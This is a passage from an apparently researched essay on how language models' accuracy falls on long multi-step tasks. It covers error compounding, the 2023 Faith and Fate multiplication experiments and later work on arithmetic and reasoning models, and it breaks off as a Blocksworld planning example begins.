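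Chapra and colleagues report that the formula fits every case, but it doesn't match all their accuracies at individual lengths. It fits Claude on the variables task, where it predicts 94% at five steps and 52% at fifty, and Claude scored 98% and 55%. On the grid, it predicts 48% at ten steps and 2.5% at fifty, while Claude scored 25% and 10%. DeepSeek did better on the variables task at twenty steps (53%) than at five (38%), whereas a constant error rate would make accuracy fall with length. With 40 runs per length, chance accounts for some of this but probably not for gaps that size. A mixture of easy and hard problems would produce a curve like Claude's on the grid, which drops early and then flattens.

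They also argue that real accuracy should fall faster than the formula predicts, because one error corrupts everything after it. But this corruption can't reduce the share of flawless runs, since a run with any error has already failed.

### A constant error rate

Sinha and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against a constant error rate. They removed planning and knowledge from the task as far as they could. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

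The experiment tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were small compared with the leading models of September 2025. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept the success rate above half for 68 turns, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below half within 15. Its accuracy before the first mistake must have averaged less than about 95.5% per turn. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two of them, so the difficulty lay in keeping the total while doing both.

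Part of the decline came from the length of the conversation. When the experimenters replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at turn 1. Larger models declined less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct.

Reasoning models make far fewer errors, but their error rate isn't constant either. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of equalities between variables, such as a1 = a2 and a2 = a3, and asked whether two of the variables were equal. A question's depth is the smallest number of equalities needed to connect the two. With 144 variables, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was wrong about 0.04% of the time at depth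 3 and 0.78% at depth 7.

Zheng and colleagues describe this as errors multiplying along the chain, but the increase is steeper than the compounding argument predicts. When errors are rare, a constant error rate per step makes the total error rate grow roughly in proportion to depth. Going from depth 3 to 7 should therefore a little more than double it, but it grew about twentyfold. One possible reason is that depth understates the work, because the model has to search through many equalities to find the few that matter, and a longer connection gives it more wrong paths to explore.

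The study also varied the density of the equalities and recorded the worst error rate at each size. With 144 variables, it was about 3.4% for R1 and about 1% for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode. With 200 variables, R1's worst error rate exceeded 10%. Stronger models were available when the study came out in May 2026, since these were roughly six months to a year old and GPT-5-mini was the smaller version of OpenAI's leading model of August 2025.

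DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking was wrong 4% of the time at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and about 85% at depth 3. Zheng and colleagues call this near random, but guessing on a yes-or-no question would be wrong 50% of the time. Two variables connected by a chain are always equal, so the model was mostly answering "no" whenever the list didn't state the equality directly, rather than accumulating small errors.

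### Recovery

A wrong line in the text can make the next one more likely to be wrong. Sinha and colleagues tested this by putting false totals into the record of earlier turns and checking whether the model still updated the latest total correctly. More false totals made the models less accurate at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. It also affected larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were very reliable when the record was correct.

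*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula in which each past error raises the chance of the next, so the error rate grows exponentially. The formula is illustrative, and its parameters were not fitted to data. The effect matters for tasks where a model could still correct its mistakes, because it makes recovery harder. If a task allows no mistakes, the run has already failed before the effect begins.

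Thinking mode removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards finishing the task instead of continuing the text plausibly, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting old turns also helped models that weren't thinking, which supports the second explanation.

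This measure counts an update as correct even when it starts from a wrong total, so a model can score well without correcting its old errors. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, when they wrote out their steps, but the extra tokens soon filled their context window. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. In 2025 these small models were not good at correcting their errors, though reinforcement learning has taught other models to find and fix their own mistakes.

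Models sometimes recovered from errors even without such training. In the puzzles and the optimisation problem of Dziri and colleagues, models often wrote a correct intermediate value after an incorrect computation, which the researchers attributed to memorisation. Chapra and colleagues found that 14.5% of correct final answers followed a written record that contained an error, and they interpret these answers as lucky guesses. Luck is plausible on the alliances task, which asks about one pair of people, but less plausible on the grid task, where nine different numbers can be arranged in 362,880 ways. On the grid task, the model may have written a step incorrectly but continued from the correct grid, or made a second error that cancelled the first.

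An external checker can also help a model recover from errors. Miranda proposes testing the compounding formula on models paired with a strict checker, such as the proof language Lean, which rejects invalid steps so that the model can try again. The alternative he would fit has two states, on track and off track, with some chance of getting back on track at each step. This is essentially the second proposition with a c that isn't negligible. A checker could have a very large effect. If it catches every wrong step and the model gets three independent tries at each step, each with a 1% error rate, a step fails one time in a million, and a 500-step proof succeeds 99.95% of the time.

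### How low the error rate had fallen by 2025

According to PPC Land, LeCun told a seminar at New York University in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs", which write one token at a time, "are doomed". The same month, Sinha and colleagues published measurements of how far such models could get in a single answer. They gave each model a list of words all at once and found the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. None of the models that had to answer immediately, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, got past six words.

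The leading reasoning models of the time did much better. The last column below shows the constant error rate that would produce each result if the models never corrected themselves.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The figures are approximate, because each comes from only 20 to 50 runs per model. A long sum is also an unusually easy test, since a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which theorists believe a single pass can't compute at every length. No model could multiply even two matrices without writing out the steps, but the models could multiply considerably more when they did.

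GPT-5's implied error rate puts it in the last row of the first table, and the model was more than a year old by December 2026. The compounding formula still applies to it in one sense, because at the same error rate and without any correction, it would add up a list of 20,000 words correctly only about 13% of the time.

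## The 2023 multiplication experiments

The compounding argument was the theoretical part of *Faith and Fate*. Most of the work was experimental, and its main test was long multiplication.

### Why multiplication

People can multiply three-digit numbers once they have learned a few rules, so a model that fails isn't missing some obscure fact. A short program can produce every problem of a given size, with the answer and the correct working. The amount of work is also easy to count, because the schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Two n-digit numbers therefore require n² one-digit products, which is 9 for three-digit numbers, 16 for four and 25 for five.

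The chains of carries in the computation graph also get longer. Multiplying an n-digit number by a single digit takes n products in sequence and produces one row, and the method then adds up n such rows. Dziri and colleagues drew the graph for 7 × 49 with every addition split into single digits, which gives 14 values and a depth of six. A coarser drawing gives a depth of four. They divide the number of values by the depth to get the "average parallelism" (about 2.3 here), a rough measure of how many values the method has to handle at the same time. GPT-4's accuracy fell as average parallelism rose.

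### Asking models directly

Dziri's team tested the models between January and May 2023. With no examples in the prompt, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit problems right and GPT-4 got 59%. On four-digit by four-digit problems, GPT-4 got only 4% right, according to a later summary by Dziri and colleagues. Adding a few solved problems to the prompt made little difference if they showed only the answers. When they also showed the working, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 59% to 92% on three-digit problems, but it still dropped to near zero on the hardest ones.

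That drop is too steep for a constant error rate per product. If each product had the same small chance of going wrong, GPT-4, which got 92% of the nine-product problems right, should have got about 79% of the 25-product problems right. Either longer problems made each step harder, or the model was not really carrying out the steps. Dziri and colleagues favoured the second explanation.

Random sampling probably doesn't explain the failures. Each token was sampled from only the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. A digit with a probability of 70% or more was therefore always chosen, and chance affected only the positions where no digit reached that threshold.

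### Training GPT-3 on multiplication

To test whether the models had simply seen too little multiplication, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning they continued its training on examples of one task. They used all problems with up to four digits per number and at most nine one-digit products. This included three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit problems, but not four-digit by three-digit ones. The training set had about 1.8 million question-answer pairs, and they kept some problems of the same sizes for testing.

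GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but Quanta Magazine reported that it was right 2% of the time on four-digit by three-digit problems, which need 12 products instead of 9. Dziri told the magazine that a model that understood the task "should get the implicit algorithm", and a person who had learned the method would hardly notice the three extra products.

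However, these examples showed no intermediate steps. The model had to begin with the first digit of the answer, which the schoolbook method finds last. The experiment was therefore close to a test of what GPT-3 could do in one forward pass. Multiplication is in TC0, so the proven limits on a single pass don't explain why GPT-3 failed.

In the second experiment, each training example spelled out the steps of schoolbook multiplication in about 250 tokens, compared with about 20 for a question and answer alone. For 35 × 90, the steps show 35 multiplied by 0 and then by 9, one digit at a time, with every product and carry written out, and then the two resulting rows added together. GPT-3 was trained on examples like this, with problems of up to three digits by two digits. Alexis Gallagher of the company Answer.AI, in *Faith and Fate: Transformers as fuzzy pattern matchers* (2024), reads accuracies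 between 92% and 100% off the chart for these sizes. The model failed again on larger problems.

This was a much more serious challenge to the idea that written steps solve the problem, but the written steps had gaps. The last line added all the rows at once without showing any carries, so the model still had to do the hardest addition without intermediate steps. Longer multipliers also needed more rows than any training example contained. Kraus and colleagues later found that details of this kind, such as how the text marks the current place, can determine whether a written procedure works on longer inputs. Dziri and colleagues had tried several formats and kept the one that worked best, and they acknowledged that other formats might give different results.

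### Much longer training

Small networks sometimes start to generalise long after they have mastered their training examples, a phenomenon called grokking. Dziri and colleagues looked for it in two long runs:

| Training examples | Steps | Passes through the data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 420,000 | 60 | $50,000 |
| Questions with written working | 30,000 | 40 | $40,000 |

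The ordinary runs had made 14 and 16 passes. Both long runs continued long after accuracy on familiar sizes stopped improving, but neither improved accuracy on larger problems. The researchers suspected that multiplication was too difficult for grokking to occur, and said that a method needing even more training would be too inefficient to be useful.

The researchers could not afford to train on much more data. They estimated that covering every multiplication problem up to five digits by five digits would take about 9.1 billion examples, and that fine-tuning GPT-3 on these examples, using only the answers without intermediate steps, would cost $12 million.

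Another possible cause was that language models can split numbers into tokens of several digits, which makes it harder to line up the columns. To test this, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, from scratch on 90 million problems with one token per digit. It couldn't solve three-digit by three-digit test problems, even though its training included sizes up to four by four. Because GPT2-XL never learned the sizes it trained on, the experiment doesn't show whether separate digits would have helped GPT-3 with larger ones.

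### Matching pieces of familiar calculations

Dziri and colleagues proposed that the models solve such problems by "linearized subgraph matching". A subgraph is a piece of the computation graph, and "linearized" means written out as a line of text. For example, the row 37 × 4 = 148 occurs in both 37 × 64 and 37 × 84, so a model trained on one of these problems could reproduce the row in the other without calculating it. Gallagher compares this to a search engine that finds roughly matching examples and stitches them together. This method would work well on problems of familiar sizes but fail on those that need larger pieces absent from the training data.

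To test the idea, the researchers took each value in a model's written working, together with everything that led to it, and counted how often the same piece appeared in the training data. In both multiplication and the optimisation task, pieces from problems with right final answers appeared significantly more often than pieces from problems with wrong ones. The researchers concluded that pattern matching "may be the cause" of correct answers and that exposure to such pieces explains success "in part". Because they had no access to the models' internal activity, they described the link between the working and the answer as a correlation.

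The design of the comparison also favours the hypothesis. It uses the working as the model wrote it, while the training examples contain only correct working. A piece containing a mistake therefore can't match anything in the training data, and wrong answers usually come with more mistakes. Some gap would appear even if a model followed the algorithm with only occasional mistakes. Gallagher raised a different doubt. Changes to how a transformer represents the position of digits greatly improved its addition of long numbers, and such a specific fix should not help so much if matching were a general limitation of transformers.

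When the version of GPT-3 trained on written steps correctly answered a four-digit by two-digit problem, a size it had not trained on, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. In those cases, it can't have reached the answer simply by following the written steps. Dziri and colleagues suggested that the model had memorised many questions and their answers from its original training data. There are 810,000 problems of this size, so memorising whole problems probably isn't the full explanation. GPT-3 may also have worked out parts of the answer within its forward passes. The 82.3% figure covers only correct answers, which were uncommon outside the training sizes, and the scoring also counted any value that wasn't in the reference graph as an error.

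Dziri and colleagues sorted the mistakes by where they arose. Values near the start of the graph were almost all correct, and the share of correct values fell towards zero at greater depth. More of the wrong values came from correct operations on earlier wrong values than from new mistakes. The researchers took this to mean that models can do single steps but fail to "plan and compose" them. But any calculation with an uncorrected early mistake shows this pattern, because one wrong value makes the values that depend on it wrong too.

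### Why the first and last digits come out right

Models often got the first and last digits of a product right and the middle digits wrong. In 38 × 67 = 2,546, the last digit depends only on the 8 and the 7, since 8 × 7 = 56 ends in 6. The 3 and the 6 mostly determine the first digit. They place the product between 30 × 60 = 1,800 and 40 × 70 = 2,800, so the first digit must be 1 or 2. The middle digits depend on nearly every digit of both numbers.

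Dziri and colleagues measured this with relative information gain. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing some input digits X, the gain is

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

It is 0 if the input digits reveal nothing and 1 if they settle the matter. For two five-digit numbers, the results were:

| Input digits known | Output digit | Relative information gain |
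|---|---|---|
| Both last digits | Last | 1.00 |
| One last digit | Last | 0.22 |
| Both first digits | First | 0.79 |
| Both first digits | Second | 0.09 |
| Both last digits | Second to last | 0.10 |

As expected from these numbers, GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3 got the outer digits right far more often than the whole answer. They also did well on the number of trailing zeros and the rough size of the product. The pattern appeared with and without written steps.

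Accuracy on the first digit is stronger evidence of a shortcut than accuracy on the last, because the schoolbook method also gets the last digit easily, from a single product at the start. The first digit depends on the whole chain of carries, so a model that followed the method with occasional slips should get it wrong more often than most other digits. Frequent success on the first digit therefore suggests that the models estimated it from the leading digits of the factors.

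### The puzzle and the optimisation problem

The second task was Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in each house and what pet, car or favourite sport they have. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes. According to Quanta Magazine, it solved 10% with four houses and four attributes, and none with five of each. GPT-3, fine-tuned on about 41,000 puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes, failed on larger ones.

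The third was a dynamic-programming problem, a type that an algorithm solves by building up from smaller versions. Given a list of whole numbers, the model had to choose the ones with the largest sum without taking two neighbours. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. GPT-3 trained on about 142,000 lists of up to five numbers and again did badly on lists of six to ten, with or without written steps. (An appendix swaps the training counts for the two tasks, but 142,000 is 80% of all possible lists of this kind, so it must belong here.)

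The models' partial successes on the lists resembled those in multiplication. The standard algorithm works backwards from the end of the list, so it can decide whether to take the first number only in its last steps. Yet the models got that choice right most often. The first three numbers in the list are almost always enough to predict it, with a relative information gain of about 0.97.

### What Dziri and colleagues predicted

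"Faith and Fate" hedged its central conclusion, saying that transformers "could be inherently limited in solving compositionally complex tasks out-of-the-box", which leaves room for added tools or different training. The paper noted that transformers can express solutions to all three tasks it tested. It also acknowledged that a limited budget and limited access to models like GPT-4 had prevented tests of larger datasets and longer training, and it invited groups with more resources to try. For practical use, it recommended tasks that have few steps or tolerate some error, and suggested pairing transformers with planning modules or methods that revise a draft.

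Other sentences were much stronger. Dziri and colleagues tested written steps in both training and prompts. They blamed the way these models generate text and concluded that the problem "cannot be resolved by instructing the model" to write out its steps. The abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference states that performance "can rapidly decay" as tasks become more complex, but Dziri wrote in a December 2023 summary that it "will rapidly decay".

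These claims concern different kinds of limit:

| Claim | Kind of limit | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on small problems fails on larger ones | Training limit | The same training producing a model that handles larger ones |
| Training for much longer doesn't help | Training limit | A longer run of the same kind that generalises |
| Written steps cannot resolve the problem | In-principle limit, as worded | One transformer that multiplies reliably at any length by writing its steps |
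| Accuracy decays as errors accumulate | Depends on the per-step error rate and the chance of recovery | Errors rare enough, or corrected often enough, for long calculations to succeed |
| Models succeed by matching familiar pieces | An explanation for a training limit | Reliable success when the training data lack the larger pieces |

The claim about written steps goes furthest beyond the evidence. Its stated reason is that transformers must work sequentially, choosing one word after another without an overall view of the task. But the schoolbook method is also sequential, and each step needs only the current digits and the carry. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 proof about chains of thought also implies that an idealised transformer can multiply numbers of any length by writing out steps. The claim was therefore wrong from the start as a limit in principle, though it accurately described how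 GPT-3 responded to this format and this training.

All the main fine-tuning results came from one model, GPT-3, which the researchers could train only through OpenAI's service. The results show that near-perfect scores on familiar problem sizes don't prove that a model has learned the algorithm, and that neither more passes through the data nor worked examples guarantee that it will. The experiments couldn't separate the effect of the transformer design from the effects of GPT-3's earlier training, its way of reading numbers, or the layout of the working. The researchers also trained GPT-3 only to reproduce example text. They didn't reward it for reaching correct answers by its own steps or teach it to find and fix mistakes. Dziri told Quanta in January 2025 that if researchers work out how the models perform a task, "we can probably fix them".

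## Multiplication since 2023

Dziri and colleagues drew their main conclusions from one model and a few ways of training it. Researchers have since tried other models, training methods and ways of writing numbers. Their experiments fall into three groups, which need to be scored separately. Some train a small network only on multiplication, some let a general-purpose reasoning model write any number of steps, and others make a general-purpose model answer immediately.

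### Removing the written steps gradually

A network trained only on questions and answers isn't shown how to get from one to the other. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes a way to teach this, in which a teacher network learns to multiply by writing out the steps and a student network learns to use the teacher's internal activity without writing them. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, scored 96% on five-digit by five-digit problems with this method, compared with 2% when trained only on questions and answers. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, scored only 10% with the same method.

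Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got much better results from GPT-2 Small with a simpler method. They trained it to write out long multiplication before the answer, then deleted the working from the training examples eight tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and trained it further after each deletion until only questions and answers were left. Each deletion is meant to be small enough for the network to learn to compute the missing part internally. Deleting 16 tokens at a time worked less well.

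| Digits in each number | Ordinary training, no steps | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters. GPT-4 is much larger, but with five worked examples in its prompt it scored 44% on five-digit multiplication and 0% on nine-digit, even when it wrote out its steps. At 11 digits, the gradual method's accuracy fell to zero once all the working was removed. With part of the working left in, the network still got more than 70% right and ran four times as fast as with all of it.

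These networks write the answer one digit at a time, starting with the last digit, so they get up to 18 forward passes on a nine-digit problem. GPT-3 had to start with the first digit, which is harder. Deng and colleagues also trained and tested each network on a single problem size. Their results show that a small transformer can multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps, but not whether training on small problems prepares a model for larger ones.

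### What the successful network computes

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) scaled the experiment down so they could examine the network's internals. They used four-digit numbers and a network with two layers of four attention heads each, the smallest for which gradual removal worked. Trained that way, the network got every test problem right. With ordinary training, the same network got about 1% right, and neither 60 passes through the data nor a 12-layer version did any better.

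Ordinary training doesn't always do this badly. Bai and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on 80,800 examples. Deng and colleagues started with a network already trained on general text, gave it ten times as many examples, and reached 29% accuracy. They also list a two-billion-parameter model, MathGLM, that scored 95% at four digits and 90% at five without written steps. Much more scale can apparently make up for a poor training signal, at least at these sizes.

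To multiply 8,331 by 5,015 and get 41,779,965, the small network has to work out a running sum for each column of the answer. The running sum is the total of the digit products that belong to that column, plus the carry from the column to its right. Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry.

| Column | Digit products | Running sum | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
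| Ones | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tens | 1 + 15 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 0 + 3 + 15 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Thousands | 5 + 0 + 3 + 40 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | 15 + 0 + 8 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | 15 + 0 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Millions | 40 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| Ten millions | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Bai and colleagues looked for the running sum in two ways. They changed one input digit at a time and measured how strongly this affected each output digit. In the successful network, the middle output digits were affected by all the input digits they depend on, while in the failed one some of these effects were missing. They also fitted a linear formula to estimate the running sum from the network's internal numbers, and it was far more accurate for the successful network.

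In the first of the network's two layers, each head attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about that pair at the current position in the text. Different positions hold different pairs, so together they act as a store of digit products. To produce an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the few earlier positions that hold the pairs needed for it. For the hundreds digit, two heads attend to three positions each, which together cover the three products in that column and the products that contribute to the carry.

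The network represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagonal face and the odd digits on the other. Each digit's position therefore encodes its parity and its remainder after division by five, which together identify it. The failed network showed no such pattern.

Under ordinary training, the network learned the ones, the tens and the leading digit almost immediately, and the hundreds later. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit, though it got about 81% of all individual digits right. GPT-4 and GPT-3 had shown the same weakness on middle digits in 2023.

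Bai and colleagues then got the failing network to multiply without showing it any worked steps. They added a second training target that required two attention heads in the second layer to predict the running sum at every answer digit, and accuracy rose to 99%. The architecture and the problems hadn't changed, so the original failure came from how the network was trained. The fix isn't general, though, because someone has to know the algorithm to choose which quantity the network should predict.

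### Changing how the network sees the digits

Another approach changes the input. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) labels each digit with its place in the number, so that a network can easily line up the columns. A looped transformer with these labels multiplied numbers of up to 15 digits almost perfectly, all within the range of sizes it had trained on. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, encoded each number as a single token containing its binary form, and found that even small language models could then learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

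*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that distant digits interact only because people write numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells. A 321-parameter network working on such a grid gave exact products for numbers 683 times as long as those it was trained on. However, the network isn't a transformer, and its designers derived both the grid and the local updates from long multiplication, so much of the algorithm was in place before training began.

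Writing out the steps can still fail if one step is too large. The six-layer network in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) splits 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40. The network got the digit products and zeros right, but then had to add as many as nine numbers in one line, and it scored 0% overall. The paper concludes that six layers aren't deep enough for this sum. That seems doubtful, since Bai and colleagues' two-layer network combined 16 digit products without writing any of them down. That network wrote its answers last digit first and trained with gradual removal, and either difference could matter more than the number of layers.

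### Reasoning models with room to write

Deng has also tested commercial models. In an interview with the University of Waterloo, where he teaches, he said that o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits, while the earlier GPT-4o struggled at four. He pointed out that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers will have little trouble with ten. Dziri had made much the same criticism of GPT-3, using numbers less than half as long.

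Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. They scored multiplication by how many leading digits were correct before the first error. Models that did little or no reasoning scored at most 60%, or about nine digits out of 15. Reasoning models did better when they could write at length, typically using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for one of the harder calculations. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but couldn't check whether the closed models used them internally, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

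*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), a developer's informal test updated in June 2026, gave models seven problems with five attempts at each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. In May 2025, no model was marked correct on the hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, but the software had rounded the answer key, so a correct answer would have been marked wrong. sanand0 didn't rerun the older models. Models may also have memorised the answer, because the product is well known. The perfect scores are good evidence that the three models can solve the smaller problems, but weak evidence that they can multiply nine-digit numbers in general.

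The October 2026 study *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* is more systematic, though its models are weaker. It tests eight open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters on multiplying numbers of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7. The schoolbook method also works in base 7, but carries happen at seven instead of ten, so memorised multiplication tables are less useful. Each model had 32 attempts at each of 50 problems per size, with at most 10,240 tokens per attempt.

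The models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest, with an average of 40% of problems unsolved after 32 attempts. A seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did not solve 6% of the three-digit problems and 74% of the four-digit ones. The 14-billion-parameter version solved 14% of six-digit problems on its first attempt and 84% within 32. If every problem had been equally hard for it, 32 independent attempts would have solved about 99%, so some problems must have been much harder than others. A problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, so a user without the answer would still have to work out which attempt was right.

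### How many tokens long multiplication needs

A ten-digit problem needs far fewer than 10,240 tokens. Deng and colleagues' working has one row for each digit of the multiplier, with running totals between the rows. If each digit is its own token, multiplying two n-digit numbers this way takes exactly 3n² + n − 6 tokens at all four sizes they tested. Dziri and colleagues' format used more tokens, roughly 40 per digit product. The table extends both formats to larger numbers.

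| Digits in each number | Digit products | Compact working | Wordy working (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 74 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| 10 | 100 | 304 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| 20 | 400 | 1,214 tokens | 16,000 tokens |

Real problems vary around these figures because zeros reduce the work. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits strongly predicts accuracy. By this measure, 4,000 × 3,000 scores 16 and 4,783 × 3,926 scores 64.

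A cap of 10,240 tokens would therefore rule out only the wordy format at around 16 digits or more. Yet the models in the October study used an average of 7,391 tokens per attempt at base-7 multiplication with at most ten digits, which is close enough to the cap that many attempts probably ran out of tokens. Kreitner and colleagues' models also wrote far more than the compact format needs, which is under 700 tokens for two 15-digit numbers. The token limit matters in these tests mostly because of how the models use their tokens, since the arithmetic itself would fit easily.

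More tokens don't always help reasoning models multiply. Dalton (2025), in *Replicating "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper with Simple Arithmetic*, found that they broke down on long multiplication even when they should have had enough tokens to finish, and that they wrote less instead of more once the problems passed a certain size. Dalton concluded that the models rely on heuristics and can't apply an algorithm to problems of any length. The shorter outputs make this hard to judge, because when a model abandons the long method early, we can't tell how accurately it would have carried it out.

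Accumulated errors are another possible cause, even if the chance of error at each token is small. In the compact format, a model with a 0.1% chance of error per token and no correction would get about 93% of five-digit problems right, 74% of ten-digit ones and 30% of 20-digit ones. GPT-2 Small shows that a small transformer can be much more reliable than that after training on the task. Its accuracy at nine digits rounds to 100% with 246 tokens of working, which implies an error rate of at most about 0.002% per token.

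### Models that must answer at once

Without written steps, general-purpose models reach their limit much sooner. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models in a study from July 2026. They report that most models solve over 90% of three-digit by three-digit problems this way, and that five-digit problems are beyond the leading models. In between, they gave each model 1,000 four-digit problems, with ten solved examples in the prompt. Some of the results were:

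| Model | Four-digit problems correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% |

GPT-4 had scored 4% at this size, so the best models have gained about one digit since 2023. The exact scores are uncertain, partly because Baherwani and colleagues discarded answers in which a model ignored the instruction and wrote out its reasoning first. Discarding these answers can inflate a score, because models are more likely to write out reasoning on harder problems. For most models the researchers could prevent this by starting the answer themselves, but GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 don't allow that. Qwen3.5's score also depended on the set-up, dropping to 90.6% when the researchers ran the model on their own machines and to zero without the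 solved examples.

The mistakes of much smaller models give some clues to how models multiply without writing out the steps. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models with roughly one to three billion parameters on 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. Qwen3.5-2B answered 26.5% of the three-digit by three-digit problems correctly, and its wrong answers across the whole set were off by only 1.1% on average.

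When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Random errors would match only about 44% of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one instead, which Bolton and colleagues attribute to faulty carries. The model may represent parity separately from the rest of the digit, as Bai and colleagues' small network does, which would explain the parity pattern. But the pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, and nobody has yet looked inside the models for a separate representation of parity.

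A network of GPT-2 Small's size can learn to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps, so the five-digit barrier can't come from the transformer design alone. General-purpose models have many other things to learn, and developers have little reason to train them to multiply long numbers unaided when the models can write out the steps or use a calculator.

### Which ceiling fell

Dziri and colleagues claimed that writing out the steps cannot resolve the problem, which has proved wrong in practice as well as in theory, at least up to nine digits. Their narrower finding, that a transformer trained on small problems fails on larger ones, has held up better. Deng and colleagues trained a separate network for each size, labelling the digits gave near-perfect results only within the training range, and the network that went far beyond its training length wasn't a transformer.

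The limit for models that answer immediately has risen from about three digits to about four. It may have risen again, since nobody seems to have published a test of five-digit products on leading models released after July 2026, and Baherwani and colleagues give no scores at that size. Nobody seems to have run a test like Deng's of o1, with random problems at every size and no tools, on current models either. It is therefore unknown how reliably the best reasoning models of late 2026 can multiply two 20-digit numbers without tools, although the compact working would take them only about 1,200 tokens.

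## Planning benchmarks, from near-total failure to rivalling specialised planners

Long multiplication follows a fixed procedure, so a model only has to carry it out. In a planning problem, the model also has to choose the steps, and a bad early choice can ruin the rest of the plan. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, already had formal problems, programs that solve them and programs that check the solutions. They used these to test language models, and some concluded that language models cannot plan.

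### A three-block problem

In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands next to them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. There are four kinds of action: the hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one from another block, or stack one onto another block. Every action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Six actions solve the problem:

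| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is on A, nothing is on C, the hand is empty | The hand holds C |
| Put down C | The hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table |
| Pick up B | B is on the table, nothing is on B, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
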